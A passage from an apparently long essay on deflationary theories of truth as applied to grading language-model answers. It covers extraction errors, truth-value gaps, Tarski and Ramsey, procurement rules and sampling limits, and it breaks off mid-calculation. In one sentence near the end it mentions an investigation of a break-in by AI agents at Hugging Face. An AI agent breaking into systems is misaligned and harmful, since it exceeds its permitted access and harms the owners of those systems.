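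*Are truth and reference quasi-disquotational?* (2003) argues that Field's two-part account fails as an analysis of the ordinary concept of truth. But the account seems about right as a description of how an auditor has to handle a foreign-language answer.

### "I", "here", "now" and the rest

Plain disquotation can go wrong even between two speakers of the same language. In an example from *What Should Deflationism Be When It Grows Up?* (Horisk 2005), Fred says "I would not make a good clergyman" and Mary replies "What Fred said is true". If Mary just removes Fred's quotation marks, she says that *she* would not make a good clergyman. To avoid this, Quine applied "true" to particular utterances (sentence tokens) instead of to the sentence in general. Field applies it to a sentence on an occasion and adjusts the disquotation for the speaker, place and time. Mary's remark then implies, as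 it should, that Fred would not make a good clergyman.

This is a common problem. Heck finds it hard to think of any sentence outside mathematics and official science that doesn't depend on context in some way, if only through its tense. Pure disquotation therefore works only for what I say myself, right now, in words that I understand. Model outputs never meet this condition. Here are some typical examples:

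| What is unsettled | Output | What the auditor has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "I can't search the web" | Which system this was, and which tools it had |
| Place | "You can drive at 16 here" | Where the user was |
| Time | "The museum is closed now" | When the model answered |
| Pronouns | "She won it twice" | Who won what |
| Ambiguity | "The bank has closed" | Whether it closed for the day or for good |
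| Implied scope | "Everyone is on the bus" | Which group "everyone" covers |

The date matters even for the first answer in the log, that Canberra is the capital of Australia, though it doesn't matter for "37 + 15 = 52". The federal parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927, and countries occasionally move their capitals. The auditor should therefore read "is" as referring to the day the model answered. If Australia moved its capital next year, the old answer would still deserve its grade.

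The surrounding conversation usually settles these points. Suppose a user had asked how the International Olympic Committee began, and that the fifth entry was the end of this answer:

"Pierre de Coubertin visited the games at Much Wenlock, in England, in 1890. In 1892, in Paris, he proposed reviving the Olympics. It was founded there two years later."

The auditor can now fill in the last sentence piece by piece. "It" can't be the Olympics, which nobody founded in the 1890s in the relevant sense, and the question was about the committee. "There" is most naturally Paris, the last place mentioned. "Two years later" counts from the proposal of 1892. The result is:

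The International Olympic Committee was founded in Paris in 1894.

A judge can check this claim without seeing the conversation, and it is true. The auditor should keep the original sentence next to the claim in the file, because each of the three replacements was a decision that someone else may want to check.

### What extraction errors do to a grade

Auditors often automate this work for long answers. One language model splits the answer into short claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and another model grades them. Mistakes in the rewriting lead to wrong grades for the original answer, even if the second model grades the rewritten claims correctly.

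In the Olympic example, a careless rewriter might attach "there" and "two years later" to the visit to England. The judge would then receive "The International Olympic Committee was founded in Much Wenlock in 1892" and correctly mark it false, although the model's answer did not contain that claim. A rewriter can also hide a real error, which is harder to notice. If the original answer had wrongly given "three years later", a rewriter with the correct date in its training data might still write 1894, perhaps because it treats the error as a typo. The judge would then pass a claim that was not in the answer.

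Splitting the answer can also change its score without changing any individual grade. Say an answer makes ten claims, of which eight are true, so that it should score 80%:

| What goes wrong in extraction | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| It drops one of the false claims | 8 of 9, or 89% |
| It garbles one true claim into a false one | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| It splits one true claim into three true ones | 10 of 12, or 83% |

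These errors may not cancel out over many answers. Let *t* be the share of a model's claims that are true, and suppose the rewriting turns a fraction *a* of the true claims into false ones and a fraction *b* of the false claims into true ones. The measured share will be *t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*. If *t* is 90% and both fractions are 5%, the measured share is 86%. When the two fractions are equal, the errors lower an accurate model's measured share because it makes more true claims than false ones. In practice *b* is probably smaller than *a*, unless the rewriter is correcting mistakes, because there are many more ways to change a date to a wrong one than to the right one.

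To estimate *a* and *b*, an auditor can have people compare a sample of claims with the original answers in the log to see whether the model *made* each claim. Checking whether the claims are true, for example in an atlas, isn't enough.

### Does the model claim anything?

All this assumes that the model claimed something. Some philosophers deny that a language model can assert anything, and some doubt that its words have any meaning for it.

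Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from the ethics of conversation that present-day language models can't assert anything. Cooperative speakers are disposed to take each other's purposes properly into account and to act accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. Someone who receives this respect in a joint project and doesn't return it is free riding, so if a language model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. Almotahari thinks we owe present-day models no such respect, and concludes that they don't have it for us and aren't cooperative speakers. This rules out assertion in Almotahari's sense, which requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, by cooperating and giving their word.

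Almotahari also quotes an opposing argument from Freiman and Miller (2020). When an airport employee announces a gate change over a loudspeaker, that is an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, it has the same function, sounds the same to passengers, and gives them knowledge for the same reason, so they argue that it should count as an assertion too. One could reply that a computer has no beliefs or intentions, but Almotahari concedes that this may only settle what we call the announcement. If it passes on information in fundamentally the same way, defenders can call it a "quasi-assertion" and keep the rest of their view.

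The argument from respect is more interesting, but its weak point is the claim that we owe models nothing. Someone who thought a model was disposed to weigh its users' purposes could reverse the argument and conclude that we do owe it something. Almotahari also uses "assertion" for a specific way of passing on knowledge, and allows that others may use the word more widely. The passengers don't need to settle this, because "The flight to Vienna leaves from gate 12" is correct if the flight to Vienna leaves from gate 12, whether or not anyone gave their word.

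So an auditor can check an answer that isn't an assertion, as long as it has content. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models make up facts because they have no internal representation of propositions. According to the paper, they represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas truth belongs to whole sentences or propositions. The paper rejects a proposal by David Chalmers, who looks for propositional content in a model's middle layers and draws on theories of how we interpret a speaker from scratch.

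An audit still has something to grade, because an output can have content as a sentence of English even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it. *Language Without Propositions* itself describes a model's hallucinations as false statements, and an output can only be a false statement if it has content. If a parrot learned to squawk "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a tourist who believed it would be mistaken about Australia.

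Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, offer a way to audit a system without deciding whether the words mean anything to it. The auditor declares an intended interpretation in advance and reports every result relative to it. The framework separates what belongs to the system, such as the internal states that its inputs produce, from what the auditor supplies, including the standard of correct meaning. Two auditors with different standards would therefore get different results from the same system.

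The framework also separates the meanings of parts from those of wholes. In a toy grid world, Quigley and Maynard tested an agent that interpreted six individual symbols accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld, even though combining its own interpretations by the declared rule would have given the right result. So we can't safely infer from a system's correct use of "Danube" and "Black Sea" that it treats a sentence containing both in the usual way.

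The log's declaration could be as short as "We read each answer as a sentence of ordinary English, as the user who asked the question would have understood it on that date." The user who renamed Sydney would have understood "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as a claim about Sydney, so under this declaration the answer is false. An auditor who declared that words always have their dictionary meanings would mark it true. Quigley and Maynard admit that declaring a standard doesn't justify it, since the system may conform to the meanings the auditor assigns to its symbols even if those aren't what the symbols mean. But readers can see which interpretation the grades depend on, and can try another.

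### When an answer seems neither true nor false

Some sentences are hard to grade even after someone has filled in all the names and dates. Suppose a model writes "The present emperor of Austria lives in Vienna". Austria has no emperor, so the sentence isn't true, but "The present emperor of Austria doesn't live in Vienna" sounds no better. Philosophers call this a failed presupposition. "Canberra is a large city" is hard to grade because "large" is vague and a city of under half a million people is arguably a borderline case. Plurals can also be a problem. If half the books on a shelf are red, "The books are red" and "The books aren't red" both seem wrong.

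The obvious solution is a third grade, "neither true nor false". But that leads to the contradiction, mentioned in connection with refusals, that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives from the schema and the rule for "false". For the books, the steps are:

1. "The books are red" is not true. (Third grade)
2. "The books are red" is not false. (Third grade)
3. It is not the case that the books are red. (From 1, by the schema)
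4. It is not the case that it is not the case that the books are red. (From 2, by the rule for "false")

Line 4 denies line 3. So anyone who keeps the schema, the rule and ordinary logic can't use the third grade.

A grading scheme can use "not attempted" and "unverified" without running into this problem. "Unverified" is safe because it describes the judge's evidence. The problem arises only when the judge says that the model made a claim, that all the relevant facts are known, and that the claim is neither true nor false.

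Deflationists have different ways out, some better suited to one kind of sentence than another. A natural response to the emperor sentence is that it fails to express a proposition, so there is nothing to put in place of "p". The auditor can then treat it much like a refusal and note that Austria has no emperor. This response requires an account of truth-aptness, the capacity of a sentence to be true or false. That account may have to be more substantial than the deflationist's account of truth. In *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994), Jackson, Oppy and Smith stay neutral on whether truth is minimal but argue that truth-aptness is not. A deflationist could therefore accept a substantial account of what it takes to make a claim while still saying very little about truth.

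Epistemicists, who include Timothy Williamson and the deflationist Paul Horwich, deny that vagueness leaves a gap between true and false. They hold that "Canberra is a large city" is either true or false, but that in borderline cases we cannot know which. This implies that a single extra resident could make a city large, which many people find incredible. But the view requires no change to the schema or to ordinary logic, and it lets the auditor grade borderline claims as "unknown". It is more practical to ask for the population.

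"The books aren't red" suggests that none of the books is red (strong negation), whereas "It is not the case that the books are red" can mean only that not all of them are (weak negation). JC Beall has argued that deflationists can keep truth-value gaps by using both negations with a three-valued logic. If we call "The books are red" false only when the strong negation holds, the sentence is neither true nor false when half of the books are red. Lines 3 and 4 then no longer contradict each other, because line 4 now means only that some of the books are red. But the simple rule for "false" has to specify which negation it uses. Deflationists who appeal to gaps to solve the liar paradox also need a non-standard logic.

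An auditor who doesn't want to change logic can use just two grades, "true" and "not true". If only some of the books are red, neither "The books are red" nor "The books aren't red" (read as "None of them is red") is graded "true", and no contradiction follows. But a reader learns less from "not true" than they usually would from "false".

### Do models recognise these gaps?

How language models handle such sentences matters if they act as judges. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on plurals. They wrote 100 short scenarios, such as one about a card with five hearts, three of them red, and made ten questions from each. The models had to label sentences "True", "False" or "Neither". For mixed groups like this one, the expected label for both "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red"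 was "Neither", which is how adults often judge such sentences.

With basic instructions, the models labelled both sentences "Neither" in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model did so in 15%. On average, they labelled the positive sentence "Neither" 40% of the time and the negative one 8% of the time, and they called the negative one false 84% of the time. They had little trouble with the facts, since every model was right at least 96% of the time on "All the hearts were red" and "Not all the hearts were red".

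Better instructions did not reliably help either. When Nakshbandi and colleagues explained the rule about plurals, one model's rate of recognising the gap rose from 1% of scenarios to 56%, but another model called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the average recognition rate to 1%. Asking them to start by listing the group's members raised it to 14%, but made two models worse at questions about groups in which all or none of the members had the property.

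The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 92% of the cases where models called the positive sentence false, they had restated it with "all", "every" or "each". One model, told that five of ten dogs had barked, restated "The dogs barked" as "all the dogs barked" and then rejected it. Claim extraction involves this kind of rewriting, and here it determines the grade before the judge has looked at any evidence. But the prompt mentioned "all", "some" and "none", which may have encouraged the restatements, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

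Calling both sentences false may not be a mistake. If "The hearts were red" means that all of them were, and "The hearts weren't red" means that none were, then both are false of a mixed group. This is consistent with the schema and with ordinary logic, because the two sentences are not each other's negations. Nakshbandi and colleagues count the answer as wrong because they accept a theory of plurals on which there is a gap. Their results show that the models differ from many adult speakers, but a deflationist who distrusts gaps could side with the models. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than today's leading ones, which may behave differently.

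The practical danger is that people will draw the wrong conclusion from a grade. In an example from Nakshbandi and colleagues, three of five patients improved after taking a drug. If a judge marks "The patients improved" false, a reader may well conclude that the drug didn't work. An auditor can prevent this by replacing the sentence with "Three of the five patients improved", which is true, and recording that the model's wording left out the other two.

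## Claims about everything a model says: why "true" cannot simply be deleted

People who buy, regulate or build language models usually want assurances about all of a model's answers, including the ones it hasn't given yet, rather than about a single answer.

The US government has a rule of this kind for the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 set out a "truth-seeking" principle, and in December the director of the White House budget office told federal agencies to write it into their contracts (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Under this principle, language models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts" that ask for factual information or analysis. The rule will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and told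 them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them to be honest. One reason it gives is that people need to be able "to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

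In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones has decided that Smith is an infallible guide to reality. We can describe Jones's attitude without the word "true" by saying "Jones believes everything Smith says". But that sentence doesn't state what Jones believes about Smith, which is that everything Smith says is true.

The corresponding claim about a model is "Everything the model says is true". The official rules differ slightly because they use the word "truthful", which can mean sincere. A witness who is honestly mistaken is truthful in that sense. But the purchasing principle also calls for "historical accuracy", so sincerity alone wouldn't satisfy it. The principle covers only factual prompts, so a model can write a story about a dragon without breaking it. Here, "says" therefore means "claims in answer to a factual question".

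Deleting "is true" from "Everything the model says is true" leaves "Everything the model says", which isn't a sentence. If the claim were about a single answer, the auditor could write that answer out as a clause and drop "true", but here there is no particular answer to write out.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, came close to deleting "true" from an AI contract clause when it removed the word "truthful", but it still needed related words. The draft clause required a model to be "truthful", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). It requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model "respond to user prompts seeking factual information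 or analysis" (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). On their own, those words would allow a model to answer every factual question wrongly. The clause prevents this by also requiring the model to "prioritize accuracy", and an accurate answer is roughly a true one. The government also keeps the right to test models for "truthfulness".

Vought's memo tells agencies to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. A report could describe a particular violation without using "true" or "false", for example "The model told me that the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658, and it was concluded in 1648". The rule itself can't be stated this way, because nobody can list everything it forbids.

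### Tarski's two exceptions

Some of Tarski's critics argued that the equivalence schema lets us always eliminate the word "true", by replacing "'Snow is white' is true" with "Snow is white", and that his theory is therefore "sterile". In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) agreed that the word can be eliminated from sentences of that form and from longer sentences built out of them, but he gave two kinds of case where this simple elimination fails.

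The first is generalizations, and his example is "All consequences of true sentences are true". This principle is useful in an audit because an auditor who certifies a whole log as true also certifies everything that follows from it, including conclusions nobody has drawn yet. Deleting "true" in both places leaves "All consequences of sentences are", which no longer states the principle.

His second case concerns a single sentence, "The first sentence written by Plato is true". Tarski's condition for eliminating "true" is that the name of the sentence must let us reconstruct the sentence itself. "The first sentence written by Plato" doesn't meet this condition, because no surviving record tells us which sentence that was. A name formed with quotation marks does, and so does a letter-by-letter description. Elsewhere in the paper, Tarski describes "snow is white" by giving each letter's place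 in the alphabet, so that "is" becomes the 9th letter followed by the 19th. A reader can decode that description and then drop the word "true".

Suppose a developer hands the auditor an encrypted file containing one answer and promises that the answer in the file is true. Until someone decrypts the file, the auditor is in the same position as a reader of Tarski's sentence about Plato. There is a way round this if the auditor knows that the question was "Does the Danube flow into the Black Sea?" and that the model had to answer yes or no. The developer's promise then amounts to this:

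Either the answer in the file is "yes" and the Danube flows into the Black Sea, or it is "no" and the Danube does not flow into the Black Sea.

This sentence doesn't contain "true". But if the model could write anything, the list of alternatives would be as endless as the one for "What Joe said is true".

The word "true" is even harder to delete from claims about future answers. "The model's first answer tomorrow will be true" refers to an answer that doesn't exist yet, to a question nobody has asked. A purchasing contract is almost entirely about such answers. The auditor can check each one against an atlas when it arrives, without using the word "true", but the government has to sign the contract before then.

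Tarski allowed for another kind of elimination, since anyone who has a definition of "true" can always replace the word with its definition. But he pointed out that the result would still be a statement about sentences, whereas the simple elimination gives a statement about snow. He also thought that an exact definition was possible only for languages with an exactly specified structure, such as those of formal logic. For ordinary languages he expected only an approximation, so an auditor of answers in English can't rely on this method. Tarski added that if eliminability by definition made a notion sterile, every defined notion would be sterile, which he thought absurd.

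### Ramsey's "He is always right"

Ramsey had discussed a similar example in 1927. He admitted that there didn't seem to be any way to say "He is always right" in ordinary language without a word like "true". He then removed the word in two steps:

1. He is always right.
2. For all p, if he asserts p, then p is true.
3. For all p, if he asserts p, then p.

The second line spells out the first. Ramsey got from the second line to the third by applying the redundancy view. Adding "is true" to any sentence we put in for "p", such as "Caesar was murdered", doesn't change what the sentence says, so we can drop "is true".

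The same method works on Tarski's second case. In a 1929 note, Ramsey analysed "B is true", where B is somebody's belief, as "For some p, B is a belief that p, and p". We can say of the encrypted file that, for some p, the answer in the file is that p, and p. Ramsey replaced the whole sentence with one of a new kind, so this doesn't refute Tarski, who was talking about simply crossing the word out.

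"If he asserts p, then p" is a complete sentence, because "p" stands in for a whole sentence with its own verb. It sounds unfinished to most people because they expect another verb at the end. English pronouns stand in for nouns, so "If the model says it, then it" needs "is true" to become a sentence. Ramsey's "for all p" is a propositional quantifier, and his version of the redundancy view depends on whether we can understand this device without already understanding "true".

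### Three ways to write the general claim

Here are three possible substitutes for "Everything the model says is true", with M for the model:

| Substitute | Wording |
|---|---|
| A list of conditionals | If M says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then Canberra is the capital of Australia; and so on |
| A propositional quantifier | For all p, if M says that p, then p |
| An ordinary quantifier with "true" | For all x, if M says x, then x is true |

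The list is the most concrete option. For the original four-entry log, it has four conditionals. The last one, "If M says that the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658, then it was concluded in 1658", is false because M did say so and the peace was concluded in 1648. This makes the whole list false, which is the right result.

Suppose the log contains only the first three answers. All three conditionals are true. But the model may also have said "Sydney is the capital of New Zealand", and someone may have removed that answer before the auditor saw the log. The conditionals would still be true, but not everything the model said would be. To conclude that everything the model said was true, the auditor therefore also needs the premise that the model said nothing else.

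This premise is also a generalization, but it doesn't need the word "true": for all x, if M said x, then x is one of the three answers in the log. An auditor would check it against billing records or the numbering of the entries, not an atlas. So for a finite log that the auditor has read, the list and the extra premise do eliminate "true", but the auditor must write a longer report and make sure that the log is complete.

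The list cannot cover answers that nobody has read or answers the model has not yet given. It also cannot express the belief of someone who trusts the model without knowing what it has said. For these purposes we need one of the two quantifiers.

Those two look different, but they agree on every answer. For the claim about the Danube, they give:

1. If M says that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, then the Danube flows into the Black Sea. (Propositional quantifier)
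2. If M says that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, then the claim that the Danube flows into the Black Sea is true. (Ordinary quantifier)
3. The claim that the Danube flows into the Black Sea is true if and only if the Danube flows into the Black Sea. (Schema)

The first two lines differ only after "then", and the third line lets us swap one ending for the other. We could do the same for any other claim by using its own instance of the schema. The match depends on letting x stand for claims. If x stood for strings of words, we would run into the earlier problems with "I" and "now". The match also depends on having a sentence to put in for "p", so a claim that nobody could put into words would fall under the ordinary quantifier but might not fall under the other one.

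Quine used this equivalence to explain what "true" is for. We can generalize from "If Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal" to all men because "Socrates" is a name and men are objects we can talk about. "If time flies, then time flies" is harder to generalize because "time flies" doesn't name anything. Quine's solution, which he called semantic ascent, was to talk about sentences instead, since sentences are objects too. We can then affirm every sentence of the form "If p, then p" by saying that they are all true.

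Stephen Leeds, following Quine, described such a generalization as a way of expressing a conjunction that may be infinite. "Everything M says is true" stands in for "If M says that aardvarks amble, then aardvarks amble; and if M says that bison bathe, then bison bathe; and …", with a clause for everything M could say. The truth predicate lets us use the ordinary word "everything" instead of writing out the conjunction.

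A model with a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers. But a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different answers of exactly 20 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to write out, so the practical need for "true" doesn't depend on the number of answers being infinite.

Leeds's description also faces a logical objection. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge point out that even an infinite conjunction of instances is not a genuine generalization. The missing log entry raised the same problem: however long a list is, we need a further claim that nothing is missing from it. They call the result "fragmentation" because it breaks a unified principle into separate cases.

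I think this objection, though correct, matters more for the meaning of the general claim than for its grade.

If the conjunction covers everything the model could say, it is true exactly when the generalization is. But somebody can understand and believe "Everything the model says is true" without having a view about bison. This difference between the generalization and the conjunction of its instances also makes it hard to prove the generalization from those instances, an objection Anil Gupta has raised against Horwich.

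### Is truth hidden in "for all p"?

"For all p, if M says that p, then p" doesn't contain the word "true", but it may still rely on the concept of truth, depending on what "for all p" means.

The quantifier is usually explained by substitution. We replace both occurrences of "p" in "if M says that p, then p" with the same sentence, and the quantified claim holds if every sentence formed this way is *true*. Because this explanation uses the word "true", it is circular for anyone who hoped to explain truth with the quantifier. As mentioned earlier, this is why Horwich keeps such quantifiers out of his theory.

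Hartry Field avoids the circularity by treating the quantifier as an abbreviation for a conjunction, possibly an infinite one, of all the instances, but this brings back the problem of fragmentation. Field has suggested that the quantifier could express something slightly stronger than an infinite conjunction. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge reply that he needs to explain how it does so.

Christopher Hill tried to define the quantifiers by rules of inference instead. For a universal quantifier, rules of this general kind let us infer any instance from "for all p", and conclude "for all p" when we have proved the instance for an arbitrary p. Neither rule mentions truth. But Hill's quantifiers apply to thoughts rather than sentences, and several critics doubt that it makes sense to substitute one thought for another inside a third.

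The charge of circularity may also prove too much. Bertrand Russell explained even "everything" partly in terms of truth, and logic textbooks explain "and" by saying that "p and q" is true if both parts are. Yet few people would conclude that "Canberra is in Australia and Vienna is in Austria" is about truth. People learn to use "and" long before they read a textbook, and perhaps they could learn "for all p" in the same way. A defender of Ramsey can give this reply, but it would be better to find an existing English expression that works like "for all p".

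Grover, Camp and Belnap thought they had found it in the words "it is true". On their prosentential theory, the general claim has this form:

Everything is such that, if the model says that it is true, then it is true.

Here "it is true" is a single unit that works like the letter "p", and "true" has no separate meaning. If so, "is true" can't be deleted, because that would remove part of a variable. But Armour-Garb and Woodbridge object that the theory interprets "everything" substitutionally, so the original problem returns. Brandom's later version, "For anything one can say, if the model says it, then it is true", treats only the second "it" as part of a prosentence. He uses an ordinary quantifier, which avoids the charge of circularity, but he then needs "is true" to turn "it" back into a sentence.

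The logician Arthur Prior looked to adverbs. English has words that generalize without standing in for nouns. In "Wherever she went, he had been there", for example, the word "there" takes the place of a phrase like "in Paris", not of the name "Paris". Prior invented similar words for whole sentences, and read "For all p, if he says that p, then p" as "For anywhether, if he says that thether, then thether". He also suggested a version that needs no new words. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge develop it, and for a model it comes out as:

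However the model says things are, that's how they are.

This is good English, and it doesn't contain "true". It also seems to be a generalization rather than a list of cases, and it doesn't require a collection of objects called "hows" for the quantifier to range over. Ramsey was therefore too pessimistic about ordinary language. The method also works for errors, since "The model said something false" becomes "The model said that things were a certain way, and that's not how they were".

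Some sentences translate less well. To translate "For all p, p", which means that everything is the case, Armour-Garb and Woodbridge have to revive the archaic word "everyhow". Prior also knew that propositional quantifiers can lead to paradox when speakers talk about their own claims.

A more serious worry is that "that's how things are" might just be a longer way to say "that's true". Wittgenstein equated "What he says is true" with "Things are as he says", and a correspondence theorist could accept both. But this doesn't hurt the redundancy view much. We can say how things are by saying "Canberra is the capital of Australia", without any theory of truth. If "that's how things are" only repeats somebody's claim about the world, it doesn't attribute a further property to the claim. A correspondence theorist who thinks there is such a property needs an argument for it beyond the phrase itself.

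### Adding nothing and being indispensable

The translation also runs in the other direction. Lavinia Picollo and Thomas Schindler have proved that a disquotational truth predicate can do the work of quantifiers over sentence positions, as Armour-Garb and Woodbridge report. In simple cases, we replace "says that p" with "says x", and replace "p" on its own with "x is true":

| With a propositional quantifier | With "true" |
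|---|---|
| For all p, if M says that p, then p | For all x, if M says x, then x is true |
| For some p, M says that p, and not p | For some x, M says x, and x is not true |

So a language that has either "for all p" or "true" can manage without the other. The proof doesn't show which of the two explains the other. Ramsey started from the quantifiers, and Quine from the truth predicate. An auditor can use whichever is more convenient, which in English is almost always "true".

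The claim that "true" adds nothing is compatible with the claim that we can't do without it, because the two claims use different standards. A word adds content to a sentence if it changes what the sentence claims, and it adds expressive power to a language if it lets speakers say things they otherwise couldn't. Similarly, adding zero to a number changes nothing, but we couldn't write 205 in ordinary numerals without the digit.

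"True" adds no content to "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", at least for grading purposes. But if English had no "true", "accurate", "right", "that's how things are" or any other expression that does the same job, nobody could state the government's purchasing principle. We could state each of the conditionals it implies, if we had the time, but not all of them at once.

This is compatible with deflationism, which always gave "true" an expressive purpose. It is also compatible with Ramsey's redundancy view, provided we can understand propositional quantifiers without relying on truth. Prior's reading is the best reason to think we can. But the general claims do rule out the crude version of the redundancy view, on which a writer could delete "true" wherever it occurs.

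### From trusting a model to believing an answer

The main use of a general claim about a model is to let people rely on answers that they haven't checked. Suppose an official at a federal agency asks where the Danube ends and has no atlas. The official could reason as follows:

1. Everything the model says is true.
2. The model says that the Danube flows into the Black Sea.
3. Therefore it is true that the Danube flows into the Black Sea.
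4. Therefore the Danube flows into the Black Sea.

The third line applies the general claim to one answer, and the fourth follows by the equivalence schema. The fourth line no longer contains the word "true", and the official has learned something about a river. If the first line used a propositional quantifier, the official could skip the third line.

The evidence for the first line is about the model, such as its results on earlier questions or the way its developer trained it, but the conclusion is about geography. Without a general claim, the official would need the particular conditional "If the model says that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, then it does". The official could support that conditional either by looking up the river, which would make asking the model pointless, or by appealing to the model's general reliability, which brings back the first line.

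The inference is valid, but it guarantees a true conclusion only if both premises are true. The second premise requires someone to have interpreted the output correctly. The first is false of any model that has ever made a mistake, including the one in the original log. An official who had seen only the first three answers might accept the first premise and then infer that the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658. Someone who knows the right date can instead reason that, because the model says 1658 and the peace was not concluded then, not everything the model says is true.

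While the file is still encrypted, the official can infer from the first line that the answer in it is true, but can't infer anything about rivers or treaties. Decrypting the file supplies the missing premise, and the official can then drop the word "true" and use the answer.

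## Counting true answers: rates, samples and thresholds

Three of the four answers in the original log were true, but the other had a wrong date, so "Everything the model says is true" was false of that log. Few buyers can expect perfection, so most audits report the share of answers that are true or check whether it meets a threshold, such as "At least 95% of the answers are true".

For a short log, the auditor can state a threshold without the word "true". "At least three of the four answers are true" becomes a choice between four conjunctions, each of which leaves out one answer:

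1. Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 37 + 15 = 52, and the Danube flows into the Black Sea; or
2. Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 37 + 15 = 52, and the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658; or
3. Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658; or
4. 37 + 15 = 52, and the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and the Peace of Westphalia was concluded in 1658.

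In the same way, "At least 9 of these 10 answers are true" becomes ten conjunctions of nine claims, joined by "or". The case where all ten are true needs no separate conjunction, because every group of nine then holds too. For "At least 95 of these 100 answers are true", the auditor needs one conjunction for each way of choosing 95 answers out of 100. That makes 75,287,520 conjunctions, with over seven billion clauses in total.

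A scoring rule is much shorter. The auditor could write "Entry 1 scores 1 if Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 0 if it is not", add a similar line for each of the other 99 entries, and report that the total is at least 95. But "scores 1" applies to exactly those entries that are true, so the auditor has replaced "true" with a substitute that works only for this log. A 101st answer would need a new line.

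### What "most" counts

Changing "all" to "most" in Ramsey's "For all p, if the model says that p, then p" doesn't capture "Most of what the model says is true". The conditional holds automatically for the countless things the model never says, because its first half is false. "For most p, if the model says that p, then p" would therefore be true even of a model that got everything wrong.

"Most of the model's answers are true" means that the true answers outnumber the others. To make that comparison, the auditor needs answers to count and a label that sorts them into the two groups.

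Counting answers and counting distinct claims can give very different results. Suppose a log has 100 answers, of which 90 repeat that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the other ten each make a different false claim. Then 90% of the answers are true, but only one of the eleven distinct claims is. An auditor who wants to know how often users get correct information should count answers. Counting distinct claims is better for finding out how wide a range of facts the model gets right.

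The label "true" has to fit an answer about a river as well as the answer to a sum. Things can meet the same condition in unrelated ways. If nine out of ten diners got what they ordered, one may have got soup and another fish. So being able to count truths doesn't show that they have an underlying nature in common, though an opponent of deflationism might argue that it does. A correspondence theorist could reply that the nine diners do share something, because what each ordered matched what each was served. A deflationist can accept this, because the match means only that, for some dish, the diner ordered it and got it.

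Ramsey's 1929 analysis of "B is true" has the same form, and it gives the auditor a label that works for any log:

At least 95 of the 100 answers are such that, for some p, the answer says that p, and p.

This is a single sentence without the word "true". It counts answers, which are ordinary items in a log, and uses the propositional quantifier only to sort them. Prior's adverbs give a more natural but less precise version: "Things are usually the way the model says they are". So a deflationist can accept "true" as a label for counting, and can do without it if one of these substitutes is available.

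### What a clean sample rules out

Auditors rarely grade every answer. Suppose a model has given a million answers, and an auditor grades 300 chosen at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the million were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By the usual convention, the auditor rules out any error rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. This gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, which still allows about 10,000 errors.

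| Random answers graded, all true | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Each further row takes ten times as much work as the one before. To show with the same confidence that all million answers are true, the auditor would have to grade 950,000 of them, because a smaller sample would have more than a 5% chance of missing the error if there were only one. In practice, a sample can't establish that all the model's past answers are true. It also can't include answers the model hasn't given yet, so the auditor has to assume that future questions will be like past ones.

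A sample can meet a threshold without showing that the model does. Suppose a vendor promises that at least 95% of a model's answers are true, and the auditor finds that 95 out of 100 sampled answers are. A model that was right only 90% of the time would do at least this well in about 6% of such samples, so the auditor can't even rule out a rate of 90%. The vendor's promise would have better support if all the answers in a sample of 59 were true, since a model that was right 95% of the time would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

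An auditor may not be allowed to ask enough questions to get a useful limit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits that varied the number of queries, the auditor's computing power and the auditor's access to the model's internal workings. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, while detecting lies depended more on access. They also describe an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days and could not query the main model involved.

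### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that the judge grades every answer correctly. Suppose instead that the judge passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that 90% of the answers pass. If *t* is the share of answers that are right, then:

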